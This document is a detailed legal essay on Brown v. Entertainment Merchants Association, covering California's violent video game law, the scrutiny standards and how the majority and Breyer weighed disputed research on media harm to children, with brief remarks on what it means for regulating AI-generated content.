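# Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association: disputed science on media harm in court, and what it means for evidence of AI risk

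## The California law, the lawsuit and the tests the courts apply

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that a California ban on selling or renting violent video games to anyone under 18 was unconstitutional. California had defended the ban with psychological research that linked such games to aggression in children. Five justices found this research too weak to justify restricting speech, which the First Amendment protects. Stephen Breyer, one of the two dissenters, would have accepted the research, largely because professional bodies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics had reviewed the studies and concluded that there was a significant risk.

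### Assembly Bill 1179

Leland Yee, a child psychologist and member of the California Assembly, wrote the ban. His bill at first fell short of the six votes it needed in committee, as Maragos (2005) reported in *California Game Restrictions Bill Stalls Before Passing Committee*. Legislators later replaced the contents of another bill, AB 1179, with Yee's text. That bill then passed the Senate by 22 to 9 and the Assembly by 65 to 7, according to GameSpot's *Violent games bill passes California Legislature*. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed it on October 7, 2005, saying in a statement printed by Government Technology that choosing suitable games should be up to parents. The governors of Illinois and Michigan had recently signed similar laws.

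The sections added to the California Civil Code in 2005 applied to games in which the player's options include killing, maiming, dismembering or sexually assaulting "an image of a human being". Because a great many games fit that description, the drafters added three conditions, all of which a game had to meet to count as violent: a reasonable person would find that the game, taken as a whole, appeals to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors"; it was patently offensive by community standards of what suits minors; and the violence left it without serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. The wording of these conditions comes from the legal test for obscenity, meaning sexual material so offensive that the First Amendment does not protect it. The drafters modeled the law on a New York law against selling sexual material to minors, which the Supreme Court had upheld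 in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968).

The law's alternative definition covered games that let the player injure human-like characters in an "especially heinous, cruel, or depraved" way. The drafters took some of its terms from jury instructions in federal death penalty cases. This definition made no exception for games with artistic or other merit, and California conceded on appeal that it was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court considered only the obscenity-style definition.

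The law required every violent game sold at retail in California to carry a white "18", outlined in black and at least two inches square, on the front of the package. A shop could be fined up to $1,000 for selling or renting a labelled game to a minor. Ordinary salesclerks were exempt, and a shop had a defence if it had checked the buyer's identification or if the manufacturer had left the label off.

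The Act did not stop children from playing these games. Parents, grandparents, aunts, uncles and guardians could sell or rent one to the child, and any adult could buy one and give it to a child. The two sides argued in the lower courts about whether a child could buy one with a parent present, and Breyer later read the Act as allowing it.

The legislators declared in the bill that exposure to violent games makes minors more likely to feel aggressive, to show reduced activity in the frontal lobes and to behave violently. They also declared that prolonged exposure causes psychological harm even to minors who commit no violence. The state later gave the courts several hundred pages of supporting material, and one psychologist, Craig Anderson, wrote or co-wrote roughly half the works in the bibliography. George Fouras, a psychiatrist who testified for the bill, acknowledged in Psychiatric News'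 *Psychiatric Input Contributes To Law Restricting Video Games* that few studies had looked specifically at violent games and children's behaviour. He pointed instead to studies of violent media in general.

### The lawsuit

When Schwarzenegger signed the bill, the president of the Entertainment Software Association, a trade group, predicted that courts would strike it down as they had similar earlier laws elsewhere, according to GameSpot's *Schwarzenegger signs game-restriction bill*. Ten days later, that association and the Video Software Dealers Association sued. The Act was due to start on January 1, 2006, but in December 2005 Judge Ronald Whyte, of the federal trial court in San Jose, temporarily barred the state from enforcing it, and it never took effect.

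The case had no trial. Both sides told Whyte that they had no material dispute about the facts and asked for summary judgment, a ruling on the written record. This is a little odd in hindsight, because much of the later argument depended on facts. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, tried to add declarations from six experts to its amicus brief (a brief from a non-party). Whyte struck the declarations because the experts had not gone through the usual pre-trial disclosure required of a party's experts.

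Whyte ruled for the industry in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2007) and made the ban on enforcement permanent. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in children's well-being, and said he was less sceptical of Anderson's conclusions than other judges had been. But he found that the evidence did not establish that violent games would injure children in the absence of other violent media, or that they were any worse than violent films and television. Nor had the state shown that a 17-year-old needed the same protection as a young child. Whyte also reviewed seven similar laws, from Indianapolis to Washington State, that other federal courts had already blocked.

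The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A three-judge panel unanimously ruled against it on February 20, 2009, as JURIST noted in *Ninth Circuit rules ban on video game sales to minors unconstitutional* (2009). By then California no longer relied on the danger that young players might pose to others, only on psychological or neurological harm to the players themselves. Judge Consuelo Callahan (2009), in *Video Software Dealers Association v. Schwarzenegger*, was harder on the state than Whyte had been. She held that the state's interest was compelling only if the evidence of harm supported it, and that this evidence did not. The panel wanted more evidence than California had produced, though not scientific certainty. It also rejected the "18" label because it would have forced companies to carry the state's contested opinion about a game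 rather than a plain fact.

The Supreme Court heard the case on November 2, 2010, and decided it on June 27, 2011. The case got its name because Edmund G. "Jerry" Brown had by then succeeded Schwarzenegger as governor and the dealers' association had become the Entertainment Merchants Association. Eleven states filed briefs supporting California, while nine others and Puerto Rico supported the industry.

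Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, joined by Justices Kennedy, Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan. Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts agreed only with the result, because they thought the law's definition of a violent game was too vague. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because, in his reading of history, freedom of speech had never included a right to address children without going through their parents. Breyer dissented separately and would have upheld the law on the evidence. Only six justices decided whether California had shown enough harm, and they split five to one, so the overall vote of seven to two does not reflect how they divided over the science.

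### Levels of scrutiny

How much a government must prove depends on the kind of law it has passed. The easiest test is rational-basis review, under which a law stands if legislators could rationally have believed that it would do some good. Courts use it for laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as obscenity. In *Ginsberg* the justices asked only whether New York's legislators were irrational to think the magazines harmful to minors. California wanted the same test for violence. All but one of the judges who ruled on the point, from the trial court up, applied a stricter test or said that the state had to meet one.

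Breyer was the partial exception. He thought that *Ginsberg* settled the matter in California's favour, but he also applied a strict standard to the law.

For protected speech, the main distinction is between content-based and content-neutral laws. A ban on loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral, while a ban on using them to criticize the mayor is content-based. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, courts customarily apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws and strict scrutiny to content-based ones. They are less consistent about laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally.

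Intermediate scrutiny requires that a law advance an important interest, unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly drawn to serve it. Scalia wrote that under strict scrutiny the state must identify an "actual problem", and restricting speech must be actually necessary to solve it. If a less restrictive measure would work as well, the state must use it instead. California's Act was content-based because it applied to games according to what they depict.

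The tests also differ in who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under rational-basis review, the court resolves doubt in the legislature's favour. Under strict scrutiny, it presumes the law invalid and the state must prove its case, so the state bears what Scalia called the "risk of uncertainty".

The industry had brought a facial challenge, a suit to strike down a law as written rather than its use in one case. Such a suit is hard to win in principle. Breyer, for example, asked whether a substantial number of the Act's applications would be unconstitutional when compared with its plainly legitimate ones. Because the companies sued before anyone had enforced the Act, the judges had no particular sale to a child to consider. They had to assess legislative facts, the general facts about the world on which a law rests. A trial court can routinely decide whether a shop sold a game to a 14-year-old,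 but whether such games harm 14-year-olds is a legislative fact, and judges disagree about how far to trust a legislature's judgment about it.

### Reading the research

An invented example shows why that answer is hard to get. Suppose 500 of 1,000 thirteen-year-olds play violent games, and over a year 300 of the players and 200 of the non-players get into a fight. Playing and fighting are then correlated. The usual measure of the strength of a correlation is the coefficient *r*, which runs from -1 to 1 and is 0.2 here. Researchers call such a measure an effect size. The same result can sound large or small. Players are one and a half times as likely to fight as non-players (60 per cent against 40), but only 4 per cent of the variation in fighting, the square of *r*, goes with playing.

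The correlation does not show that games cause fights. Aggressive children may prefer violent games, and Callahan pointed out that one of California's own studies had left this possibility open. Something else may also account for both the playing and the fighting. Suppose that 375 of the players and 125 of the non-players are boys, and that 70 per cent of boys and 30 per cent of girls get into fights whether or not they play. Then 300 players and 200 non-players would get into fights even if games had no effect.

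A randomised experiment avoids both difficulties. Researchers assign children at random to play a violent or a peaceful game, so the groups are alike on average before they start. But the experiment is less realistic, because researchers can't let children hurt each other in a laboratory. Instead, they measure milder behaviour a few minutes later, such as how loud a noise a child makes.

A longitudinal study follows the same children over time. If two groups fought equally often in September, but the group that spent more time on violent video games fought more by June, earlier aggression does not easily explain the difference, though an unmeasured cause, such as trouble at home, might. A meta-analysis pools the results of many earlier studies, which reduces the effect of chance but does not remove a flaw that the studies share.

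### Beyond video games

*Brown* is a leading case on how much proof of harm a state needs before it restricts speech because of its content, and the majority did not limit that requirement to games. But the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* on June 27, 2025, when it upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law that makes certain sexually explicit websites check their visitors' ages. According to a Leading Case comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, the decision's effect will probably be limited, because sexual material is the only kind of content that the Constitution protects for adults and not for minors. Legislators who want to keep children from other material because of its content, whether it comes from a game or an AI system, still face the standard of proof that California failed to meet.

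## The majority: when the evidence is unclear, the state loses

California's best chance was to avoid strict scrutiny by bringing violent games under *Ginsberg*, since its studies could at least have shown that the legislators' belief in the harm was rational. Scalia therefore addressed that argument before the studies.

### Why violent games are protected speech

His answer came largely from *United States v. Stevens*, which the Supreme Court had decided fourteen months earlier, in 2010. Congress had made it a crime to create, sell or possess depictions of animal cruelty for profit. Legislators mainly had in mind "crush videos", in which women slowly crush small animals to death for viewers with a sexual fetish. But prosecutors used the law against Robert Stevens, who sold videos of pit bulls fighting. The government argued that courts should weigh the value of a kind of speech against its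 harm to society, and that depictions of animal cruelty would then get no First Amendment protection.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for eight justices (Breyer among them), called this test "startling and dangerous". He reasoned that the American people had already weighed the benefits of free speech against its drawbacks when they adopted the First Amendment, and that a legislature cannot reweigh them for each kind of speech it thinks worthless. A few kinds, such as obscenity, fraud and incitement, have always been unprotected. Roberts allowed that there might be others that courts had not yet identified, but he wanted to see a history of restricting them. The government could show that Massachusetts colonists had banned cruelty to animals in 1641, but not that there was a tradition of banning depictions of it.

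Scalia held that *Stevens* controlled the games case. California had borrowed the wording of the obscenity test, but obscenity covers only sexual conduct, and in 1948 the Court had declined to extend it to a New York law against publications full of "bloodshed and lust". *Ginsberg* did not help the state either. In that case, New York had only adjusted an existing category of unprotected speech so that courts could judge sexual material by its appeal to minors. California wanted to create a new category of speech that would be unprotected only for children, and did not claim that it could stop adults from buying violent games.

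Scalia also found no American tradition of keeping depictions of violence from children. He pointed to the wicked queen in *Snow White*, who dances to death in red-hot slippers, and to high-school reading lists on which Odysseus blinds the Cyclops with a burning stake. California argued that a player takes part in the violence and decides how it ends. Scalia answered that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding the plot since 1969, and that taking part was a matter of degree. A test based on tradition is hard for a state worried about a new technology to meet, because the state can cite only how earlier generations treated older media.

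### The risk of uncertainty

Because the games were protected speech, California had to prove that there was an "actual problem". The state acknowledged that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could make a predictive judgment that the link existed, as the Court had allowed Congress to do in *Turner Broadcasting* (1994). Scalia replied that *Turner* applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. Under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

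He took that rule from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc.* (2000), a case about "signal bleed". Cable companies scrambled their sexual channels for homes that had not paid for them, but the scrambling was imprecise, so children could sometimes see or hear parts of the programmes. In 1996 Congress required cable operators either to block these channels fully or to show them only when children were unlikely to be watching, which regulators set as 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Most operators chose the night-time hours, so even paying adults could not watch for the other two-thirds of the day. The president of Playboy's network put its lost profit at $5 million to $10 million, according to Next TV's *Court Gives Cable-Porn Law the Boot*.

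Under a milder remedy in the same Act, any household could ask its cable company to block a channel completely, free of charge. Few households had asked, perhaps because blocking did not work well, because people did not know about it, or because signal bleed did not trouble them much. The government needed the first explanation to be right, but the trial court found that the evidence fitted the first and third equally well. The justices held that in such a case "the tie goes to free expression". FIRE's *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc* summarises the rule that once someone offers a plausible alternative that restricts less speech, the government must prove that it would be ineffective.

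Scalia applied this rule to a different kind of doubt. In *Playboy*, Justice Kennedy accepted that the government had a compelling interest in protecting children (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group*). It was unclear how many homes had the problem and whether the milder remedy would solve it. In *Brown*, the doubt was about whether the games caused the harm at all. Scalia did not discuss this difference, but extending the rule seems logically sound to me, because it would be odd to make a state prove that a milder law would fail but not that there was any harm to remedy.

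Scalia and Breyer had both dissented in *Playboy*, the case the rule came from. Scalia dissented because he thought the way the channel advertised its programmes allowed the government to ban them outright.

The best reason for the rule is that, for almost any unpopular kind of speech, a legislature can find a researcher who thinks it harmful. If unclear evidence were enough, strict scrutiny would require little more than rational-basis review. Scalia also worried about legislators' motives. Alito had described games full of dismemberment and others built around ethnic cleansing, and Scalia remarked that these descriptions arouse a reader's anger without showing whether the games make anyone more aggressive. Legislators may react the same way and restrict an idea because they hate it, while citing its effects. Clear proof of those effects helps a court distinguish concern about harm from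 hatred of the idea.

The rule's drawback is that if a kind of speech really does harm children, the state cannot restrict it until the proof arrives. Scalia also never said how much proof would be enough. He wrote of the "degree of certitude" that strict scrutiny requires, and said that proof that games cause minors to act aggressively "would at least be a beginning", which implies that even this might not be enough. He did not repeat Callahan's assurance that the state did not need scientific certainty.

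### Three findings on the research

Scalia's main complaint was that the studies did not prove causation. He adopted Callahan's criticism that nearly all of the research was correlational and that most of the studies had serious flaws, which the researchers admitted. At best, he wrote, they connected violent entertainment with "minuscule real-world effects", such as children feeling more aggressive or making louder noises in the few minutes after a game. (Results of that sort usually come from experiments, so "correlation" is a strange word for them.)

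Scalia's example was a word puzzle in which children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Psychologists use such puzzles to test whether aggressive thoughts come readily to mind. Scalia thought common sense might have predicted the result, and that the state had no compelling interest in preventing it.

He also found the effects too small, even if Anderson was right that games had some influence on children's feelings of aggression. He gave no figure for their size and did not say how large an effect would have to be.

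The remaining finding rested on Anderson's testimony in a similar lawsuit. He had said that the effect sizes for violent games were "about the same" as those for violence on television. He had also agreed that researchers had found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny or Road Runner cartoons, played *Sonic the Hedgehog*, which is rated suitable for everyone, or looked at a picture of a gun. This testimony hurt California's case because the state relied on Anderson more than on any other researcher. It mainly undermines the argument for treating games differently from other media. It does not show that violent games are harmless, and someone who believes that television violence harms children can accept all of it.

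Scalia did not claim to have shown that the games were harmless. He wrote that the justices had no business passing judgment on the legislators' view that such games corrupt the young. They had to decide only whether the state had justified restricting speech.

### The gaps in the law

California did not restrict cartoons, games for young children or pictures of guns, although its main expert attributed the same effects to them. Scalia called the Act "wildly underinclusive" and considered this "alone enough to defeat it". The concern is again with motive, because a state that says media violence harms children but restricts only one medium may really object to that medium or to the ideas in it. Scalia saw no persuasive reason why California had singled out sellers of games rather than booksellers, cartoonists or film producers.

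The second gap was that the Act exempted parents and other relatives, and nobody had to check that they were related to the child. Scalia did not believe a state would handle a serious danger this way. He added that this gap made it irrelevant whether games were worse than other media, since the Act left the games in children's hands. I find this less convincing than the point about cartoons.

 Legislators can think a product bad for most children and still trust parents to judge the exceptions.

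California said that helping parents was part of the Act's purpose. Scalia doubted that a state may punish a shop for selling protected speech to a child just in case the parents disapprove. He also thought that parents already had most of the help they needed. Under the industry's voluntary system, the Entertainment Software Rating Board gives each game submitted to it an age rating, including M for 17 and older and AO for adults only. The dealers' association encouraged shops to sell M-rated games to minors only with a parent's consent. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2009 that the games industry did better than the film and music industries at keeping mature-rated products from children.

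That left what Scalia called a "modest gap". Breyer pointed out that about a fifth of children under 17 could still buy M-rated games. Scalia replied that about 18 per cent of retailers still sold alcohol to under-age customers despite a long-standing ban, and that a state does not have a compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress towards its goal. He also thought the Act was far too broad a way to help parents, because it applied even to children whose parents did not mind what they bought.

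### Which findings decided the case

In *Sex, Lies, and Videogames*, Post, a law professor who had submitted an amicus brief on the industry's side, distinguishes two failures in California's case. The state did not prove the causal link with enough certainty to establish a compelling interest, and even if it had, the Act would have been too poorly fitted to its purpose. Post thinks the majority could have relied on the poor fit alone, and he notes that laws almost always fail once the Court has chosen strict scrutiny.

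On this view, California could have won the arguments over causation and the size of the effects and still lost the case. The comparison with other media mattered more, because the first charge of underinclusiveness depended on it. If researchers had shown that violent games were much worse than cartoons, a law that covered only games would have made sense. But the state would still have had to explain the exemption for relatives and show why the industry's ratings were inadequate.

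A state could not easily fix the law by removing the exemption, because it would then be keeping games from children whose parents approved of them. That would worsen the Act's other fault, its excessive breadth.

The passage on evidence is still more than an aside. When a court gives two independent reasons for a result, American lawyers generally treat both as binding, and Scalia put the failure of proof first. A state with a better-drafted law would still have to meet his standard of evidence. *Brown* does not show how strictly the same five justices would have read the research if the law had fit its purpose well.

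### Earlier rulings on video games

Scalia wrote that every court to consider these studies had rejected them. His sixth footnote listed the Ninth Circuit's ruling and cases from Indianapolis, St. Louis County, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Louisiana. The laws varied somewhat. For example, Illinois also required shops to post signs about the industry's ratings, according to the Media Coalition's account of the case.

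Richard Posner, a judge on the federal appeals court in Chicago, wrote the oldest of these rulings. *Sex, Violence, and the First Amendment* (Stone, 2007) called it the definitive judicial opinion against censoring violent games. The case concerned a 2000 Indianapolis ordinance that barred arcades from letting unaccompanied minors play games with "graphic violence" and required larger arcades to put such machines behind a partition.

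The trial judge, David Hamilton, had refused to block the ordinance. He asked only whether the city had a reasonable basis for believing that the ordinance would protect children, and he found one in two studies by Anderson and Karen Dill and in the wider research on media violence. Scalia's statement about "every court" is therefore slightly inaccurate, because Hamilton had accepted the research under a less demanding test before the appeals court reversed him.

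Posner (2001), in *American Amusement Machine Association v. Kendrick*, required grounds that were "compelling and not merely plausible". He saw no indication that the games in Anderson and Dill's two studies resembled those in Indianapolis arcades. Anderson and Dill had not found that games had caused anyone to commit a violent act, as opposed to feeling aggressive, or that they had raised the level of violence anywhere. They also had not shown that the interactive element produced the aggressive feelings, so the city had no evidence that games were worse than violent films. Scalia made much the same objections ten years later.

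Posner explained more fully than Scalia why children should have such strong rights. Americans can vote at 18, and he argued that they need uncensored speech before then to form their own political views. He cited the fanaticism of young German soldiers who had been in the Hitler Youth as a warning of what can happen when a government controls what children read and hear.

He was also more open to future laws. He wrote that a city might argue that it had to start somewhere and that courts should not discourage experiments, but Indianapolis had not done so. He thought it conceivable but unlikely that the city could still prove its case at a full trial. A narrower ordinance might survive if it covered games that used actors and simulated death convincingly. The Supreme Court declined to hear the city's appeal in October 2001, according to the Media Coalition.

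The list of rulings supports Scalia less than its length suggests. The judges were all considering research by Anderson and a small group of colleagues, so their agreement shows that courts repeatedly found this research unpersuasive, but it does not amount to several independent tests of whether violent games cause harm.

### Dime novels, films and comic books

Scalia placed the Act in a long line of alarms about children's entertainment. In the nineteenth century some people blamed cheap crime novels for juvenile delinquency. By 1909 *The New York Times* was reporting that the police considered moving pictures a worse influence than the novels. The Supreme Court allowed broad censorship of films in 1915, because they could be "used for evil", and did not reverse that position until 1952. Radio dramas, comic books, television and music lyrics drew similar alarm.

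Comic books are the closest parallel, because a psychiatrist led the campaign against them. Fredric Wertham told a Senate subcommittee in 1954 that no home was secure while the crime comics industry existed in its present form, and he objected even to Superman. At his urging, New York legislators had passed a ban on selling certain comics to minors, but Governor Thomas Dewey vetoed it as unconstitutional.

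Robert Corn-Revere, who had represented Playboy in 2000, filed an amicus brief in *Brown* for the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund and adapted it for *Communications Lawyer* (2011). He describes Wertham's evidence as undocumented case histories selected to support his conclusions. Wertham told the senators that there was practically no controversy on the subject, although they had data showing that delinquency had fallen while crime comics became more popular.

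Corn-Revere tells a similar story about films. In 1933 the Motion Picture Research Council published a nine-volume study of their effects on children. About one-third of its conclusions were unfavourable to films, one-third favourable and one-third neutral. The council also commissioned a popular summary, which blamed films for delinquency and promiscuity, and policymakers remembered the summary rather than the study.

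This history is a good reason to be wary when campaigners say that the science is settled. It is not evidence about video games, since the flaws in Wertham's methods have no bearing on the quality of Anderson's. It also fits awkwardly with Scalia's claim that America had no tradition of restricting children's access to violence. By 1949, as Corn-Revere recounts in Communications Lawyer, fourteen states had bills pending against comic books, most of them to ban the sale of crime comics to minors, and at least fifty cities eventually tried to regulate sales. Legislators had long wanted such restrictions, but there was no record of courts upholding them.

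### Scalia's answers to Alito and Breyer

Alito accused the majority of ignoring the possibility that new technology has new effects. Scalia replied in his eighth footnote that the studies before the Court were about that technology and fell short. He conceded that violent games might be a problem and that perhaps none of the justices would let their own children play them. But he thought a government may not restrict speech to solve even some more serious problems, such as the encouragement of anti-Semitism and the spread of political ideas hostile to the Constitution.

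Breyer had gathered a long list of studies on both sides. The U.S. Supreme Court majority replied that most of them were outside the record, meaning the evidence on which the lower courts had ruled, and that Breyer admitted he could not say whether the studies on his side were right. Alito was also not "sure" that games differed from other media in a way that mattered under the Constitution. Scalia thought these admissions were enough to decide the case, because a judge who remains unsure has to rule against the state.

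That conclusion follows if the judge's own uncertainty is what counts. But Breyer argued that a judge who cannot settle a scientific dispute can still rely on people trained to assess it. Scalia did not mention the professional bodies that Breyer cited.

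## Breyer's dissent: defer to a legislature that has expert bodies behind it

Breyer agreed with Scalia that games were protected speech and that the Act had to survive strict scrutiny. But he thought the Act restricted speech very little, and that judges should leave disputed science to legislators who had expert support. He started from *Ginsberg*, which he read differently than Scalia did.

### The *Ginsberg* precedent

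A luncheonette owner on Long Island sold "girlie magazines" to a 16-year-old boy. New York convicted the owner under a law against selling pictures of nudity to anyone under 17 if the pictures appealed to minors' "prurient, shameful or morbid" interest, offended adults' standards of what is suitable for minors, and had no redeeming social importance for minors. Adults were free to buy the magazines, which were not obscene by the adult standard.

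The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1968. Justice William Brennan relied on parents' authority over raising their children and on the state's own interest in children's well-being. He reasoned that a magazine could be obscene for children without being obscene for adults, so rational-basis review was enough.

Brennan's reasoning in *Ginsberg* was not entirely clear. Post finds passages suggesting that minors have weaker First Amendment rights, but he reads most of the opinion as adjusting the definition of obscenity. Scalia took that second view, which confines *Ginsberg* to sexual material. Breyer thought the relevant category was the "protection of children". He pointed out that the New York law covered magazines that were not obscene, and that the Court had described *Ginsberg* in a 1989 case as finding a compelling interest in protecting children from harm. On his reading, a state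 can have the same interest in protecting them from violent games. He added that he did not need *Ginsberg*'s lenient test, because California had considerably stronger evidence than that test requires.

He also gave an example that the majority never answered. After *Brown*, a state may stop a shop from selling a 13-year-old boy a magazine with a picture of a nude woman, but it may stop the sale of a game in which he ties up, tortures and kills a woman only if she is also topless.

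Post finds this troubling, although he had supported the industry, and he takes Scalia's silence as a concession. But he would resolve the inconsistency by applying strict scrutiny to sexual material too. The Court had done this in cases after *Ginsberg* about children and sexual material, including *Playboy*, instead of using *Ginsberg*'s easy test. If courts did so consistently, a state would need strong evidence to restrict either the magazine or the game. So the example is a good reason to treat sex and violence alike, but it does not favour Breyer's way of doing that over Post's.

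### How much the Act cost speech

Breyer said he would not apply strict scrutiny "mechanically". He would ask how badly a law harms speech, how important its purpose is, how far it serves that purpose and what the alternatives are, and then decide whether the harm to speech is out of proportion to the benefits. He took this wording from his dissent in *Playboy*, which Scalia had joined.

Post calls this a cost-benefit test and says it is clearly not strict scrutiny in the ordinary sense. Under such a test, a law that burdens speech only slightly can stand on less certain evidence, whereas Scalia's rule requires the same strong proof from the state however small the burden.

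Breyer's dissent might seem to conflict with the opinion he had joined in *Stevens*, in which Roberts condemned weighing speech against its social costs. Breyer answered that the government in *Stevens* wanted to put a whole category of speech outside the First Amendment, for adults as well as children, and that no one in *Brown* was asking for that. The justices in *Stevens* refused to create the category, then examined the law under ordinary First Amendment standards, and he proposed to do the same with California's. This seems a fair reading of *Stevens*, though it leaves judges weighing the value of speech at a later stage.

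Breyer called the Act's restriction modest because it stopped children only from buying, on their own, the kind of game that the industry said it wanted to keep from under-17s. Because this was a facial challenge, he looked mainly at the Act's central cases, which were sales to under-17s of highly realistic games that any reasonable maker would know were covered. The companies could sue again if the state tried to enforce the Act over sales to 17-year-olds.

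Breyer did not expect that upholding the law would endanger books or films, because he saw shooting in a video game as partly action and partly speech. He called pressing buttons to fire at human figures a "virtual form of target practice".

Breyer also answered Scalia's complaint about the exemption for relatives. He argued that parents cannot always supervise their children, citing census figures that some 5.3 million grade-school children of working parents were routinely home alone. He saw the Act as a default rule under which a shop refuses to sell a child a violent game unless a parent decides otherwise. That explains the exemption well, but he still needed evidence that games were more harmful than cartoons and films to explain why California did not restrict those too.

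### The industry's ratings as an alternative

When California passed the Act, the industry had a poor record of keeping M-rated games from minors. For a 2003 survey, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, recruited unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to try to buy M-rated games, and 69 per cent succeeded. The rate had fallen from 85 per cent in 2000 and 78 per cent in 2001, according to Jenkins (2004) on the trade site Game Developer.

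The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) reported that the figure had fallen to 20 per cent. Breyer thought this still left a serious gap and noted that the rate was nearly 50 per cent at one large national chain. That chain, Toys "R" Us, had a rate of 44 per cent and was the only retailer that did substantially worse than the rest.

These figures were out of date when Breyer used them. On April 20, 2011, two months before the decision, the FTC (2011) announced that the success rate had fallen to 13 per cent. The FTC's breakdown by shop showed that the rate at Toys "R" Us was now 10 per cent, on 31 attempts. Breyer had correctly described the 2009 report as the agency's latest to Congress. Scalia did not use the newer survey either, although it would have helped his argument.

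The percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, but both justices treated it as a measure of how many children could get a game. If each shop refuses four teenagers out of five, independently of the others, a teenager who tries five shops has a 67 per cent chance of buying the game. Even at the 2011 rate the chance is 50 per cent. Breyer's case on this point was stronger than he made it, since a determined child could get round the industry's system fairly easily.

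Breyer could have made another argument from the same page of the 2009 report. FTC staff found that all six retail websites they tested would sell an M-rated game to someone paying with a gift card, which a child can buy with cash.

But some minors would also have bought violent games under a legal ban, as Scalia's figure for under-age alcohol sales suggests. Breyer did not estimate how much adding fines to the ratings system would have reduced these sales. He relied instead on the risk that the industry might return to laxer enforcement, especially once the Court's ruling had reduced its incentive to police itself. He also doubted that parental controls on consoles would help much, since one YouTube guide to bypassing them had more than 47,000 views.

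### The research Breyer cited

Breyer began with the common-sense argument that a game that rewards violence might teach it, because games teach well. Players practise a task repeatedly and get rewards for doing it properly, which is why the armed forces train soldiers with games.

He then cited four longitudinal studies, including one of German adolescents by Möller and Krahé and one by Anderson and colleagues in Japan and the United States. He wrote that such studies had found that more exposure to violent games "causes" more aggression over the same period. "Causes" is too strong, because something the studies didn't measure could have caused the aggression, though such studies are better evidence than a one-time survey. All four studies appeared in 2008 or 2009, after the legislators had voted.

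Breyer cited laboratory experiments by Anderson and others in which people randomly assigned to a violent game showed more signs of aggression afterwards than people assigned to a peaceful one. This is a good answer to Scalia's complaint that nearly all the research was correlational, but it doesn't address his complaint that the effects were minuscule, and Breyer gave no effect sizes.

The surveys were weaker evidence because they found only a correlation. Eighth- and ninth-grade students who played violent games tended to be more aggressive. Breyer also cited a brain-imaging study by Weber, Ritterfeld and Mathiak that linked virtual violence to brain activity considered typical of aggressive thought and behaviour, but such activity during a game does not by itself show harm to the player.

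Finally, he cited a 2010 meta-analysis by Anderson and colleagues, who concluded that playing violent games was "a causal risk factor for long-term harmful outcomes".

Fewer of Breyer's sources compared games with other media. Polman and colleagues had found more aggression in children who played a violent game than in children who watched one. A 2007 book by Anderson, Gentile and Buckley described three studies with larger effects for games than for television. Those results are in tension with Anderson's testimony that the effects were about the same, which Breyer did not discuss.

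### The associations' statements

Breyer admitted that experts disputed all of this and that he lacked the training to say "definitively who is right". He therefore turned to professional associations that did have the training.

The earliest statement Breyer quoted was the *Joint Statement on the Impact of Entertainment Violence on Children* (2000), issued by six bodies, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Medical Association and the American Psychiatric Association. They wrote that over 1,000 studies pointed "overwhelmingly" to a causal connection between media violence and aggressive behaviour in some children. They had much less evidence on games, but preliminary studies indicated that the effect of interactive violence "may be significantly more severe" than that of television, films or music.

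Breyer acknowledged that the research on games was at an early stage. But he left out the associations' next sentence, in which they said more study was needed, and their assurance that they were not advocating restrictions on creative activity.

The second statement was the American Psychological Association's *Resolution on Violence in Video Games and Interactive Media* (2005). The association said that violent games increase aggressive behaviour, aggressive thoughts and angry feelings, and make players less helpful. Anderson had written or co-written four of the five works it cited for this. The association's opinion was therefore not wholly independent of Anderson, whose work the courts had already criticised.

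Breyer also quoted the American Psychological Association's view that practising violence and being rewarded for it "may be more conducive" to aggression than watching television. He did not quote the first half of that sentence, where the association wrote that the effects of violent games appeared to be similar to those of television violence. The association thought games might be worse because of learning theory, and it cited testimony at a 1999 New York State Senate hearing for the comparison.

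The association adopted the resolution in August 2005, about seven weeks before Schwarzenegger signed the Act. *Kids get aggressive after video games* (Wild, 2005) reported that the review behind the resolution had confirmed short-term aggression but that the long-term effects were still unknown. The association revised its position in 2015. According to *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*, the revised position linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime.

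By 2009 the American Academy of Pediatrics could cite longitudinal research. In the policy statement Breyer quoted, it reported that heavy exposure to violent games had increased physical aggression in as little as three months, and that other researchers had found similar effects over two years. It also wrote that the effects of virtual violence "may be even more profound" than those of television.

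In all three statements, the associations were confident that media violence was harmful but cautious about whether games were worse. California needed games to be worse to explain why it had restricted only them. Breyer wrote that there was a "significant risk" that they were, which is a fair summary of the statements, but Scalia wanted proof.

### Deference to the legislature

Breyer thought these studies and expert opinions were enough for the Court to defer to California's conclusion that violent games were particularly likely to harm children. He wrote that the Court had always owed an elected legislature some deference on legislative facts, especially technical ones, even in First Amendment cases. He cited *Turner*, which involved intermediate scrutiny, and *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a national-security case in which he had dissented.

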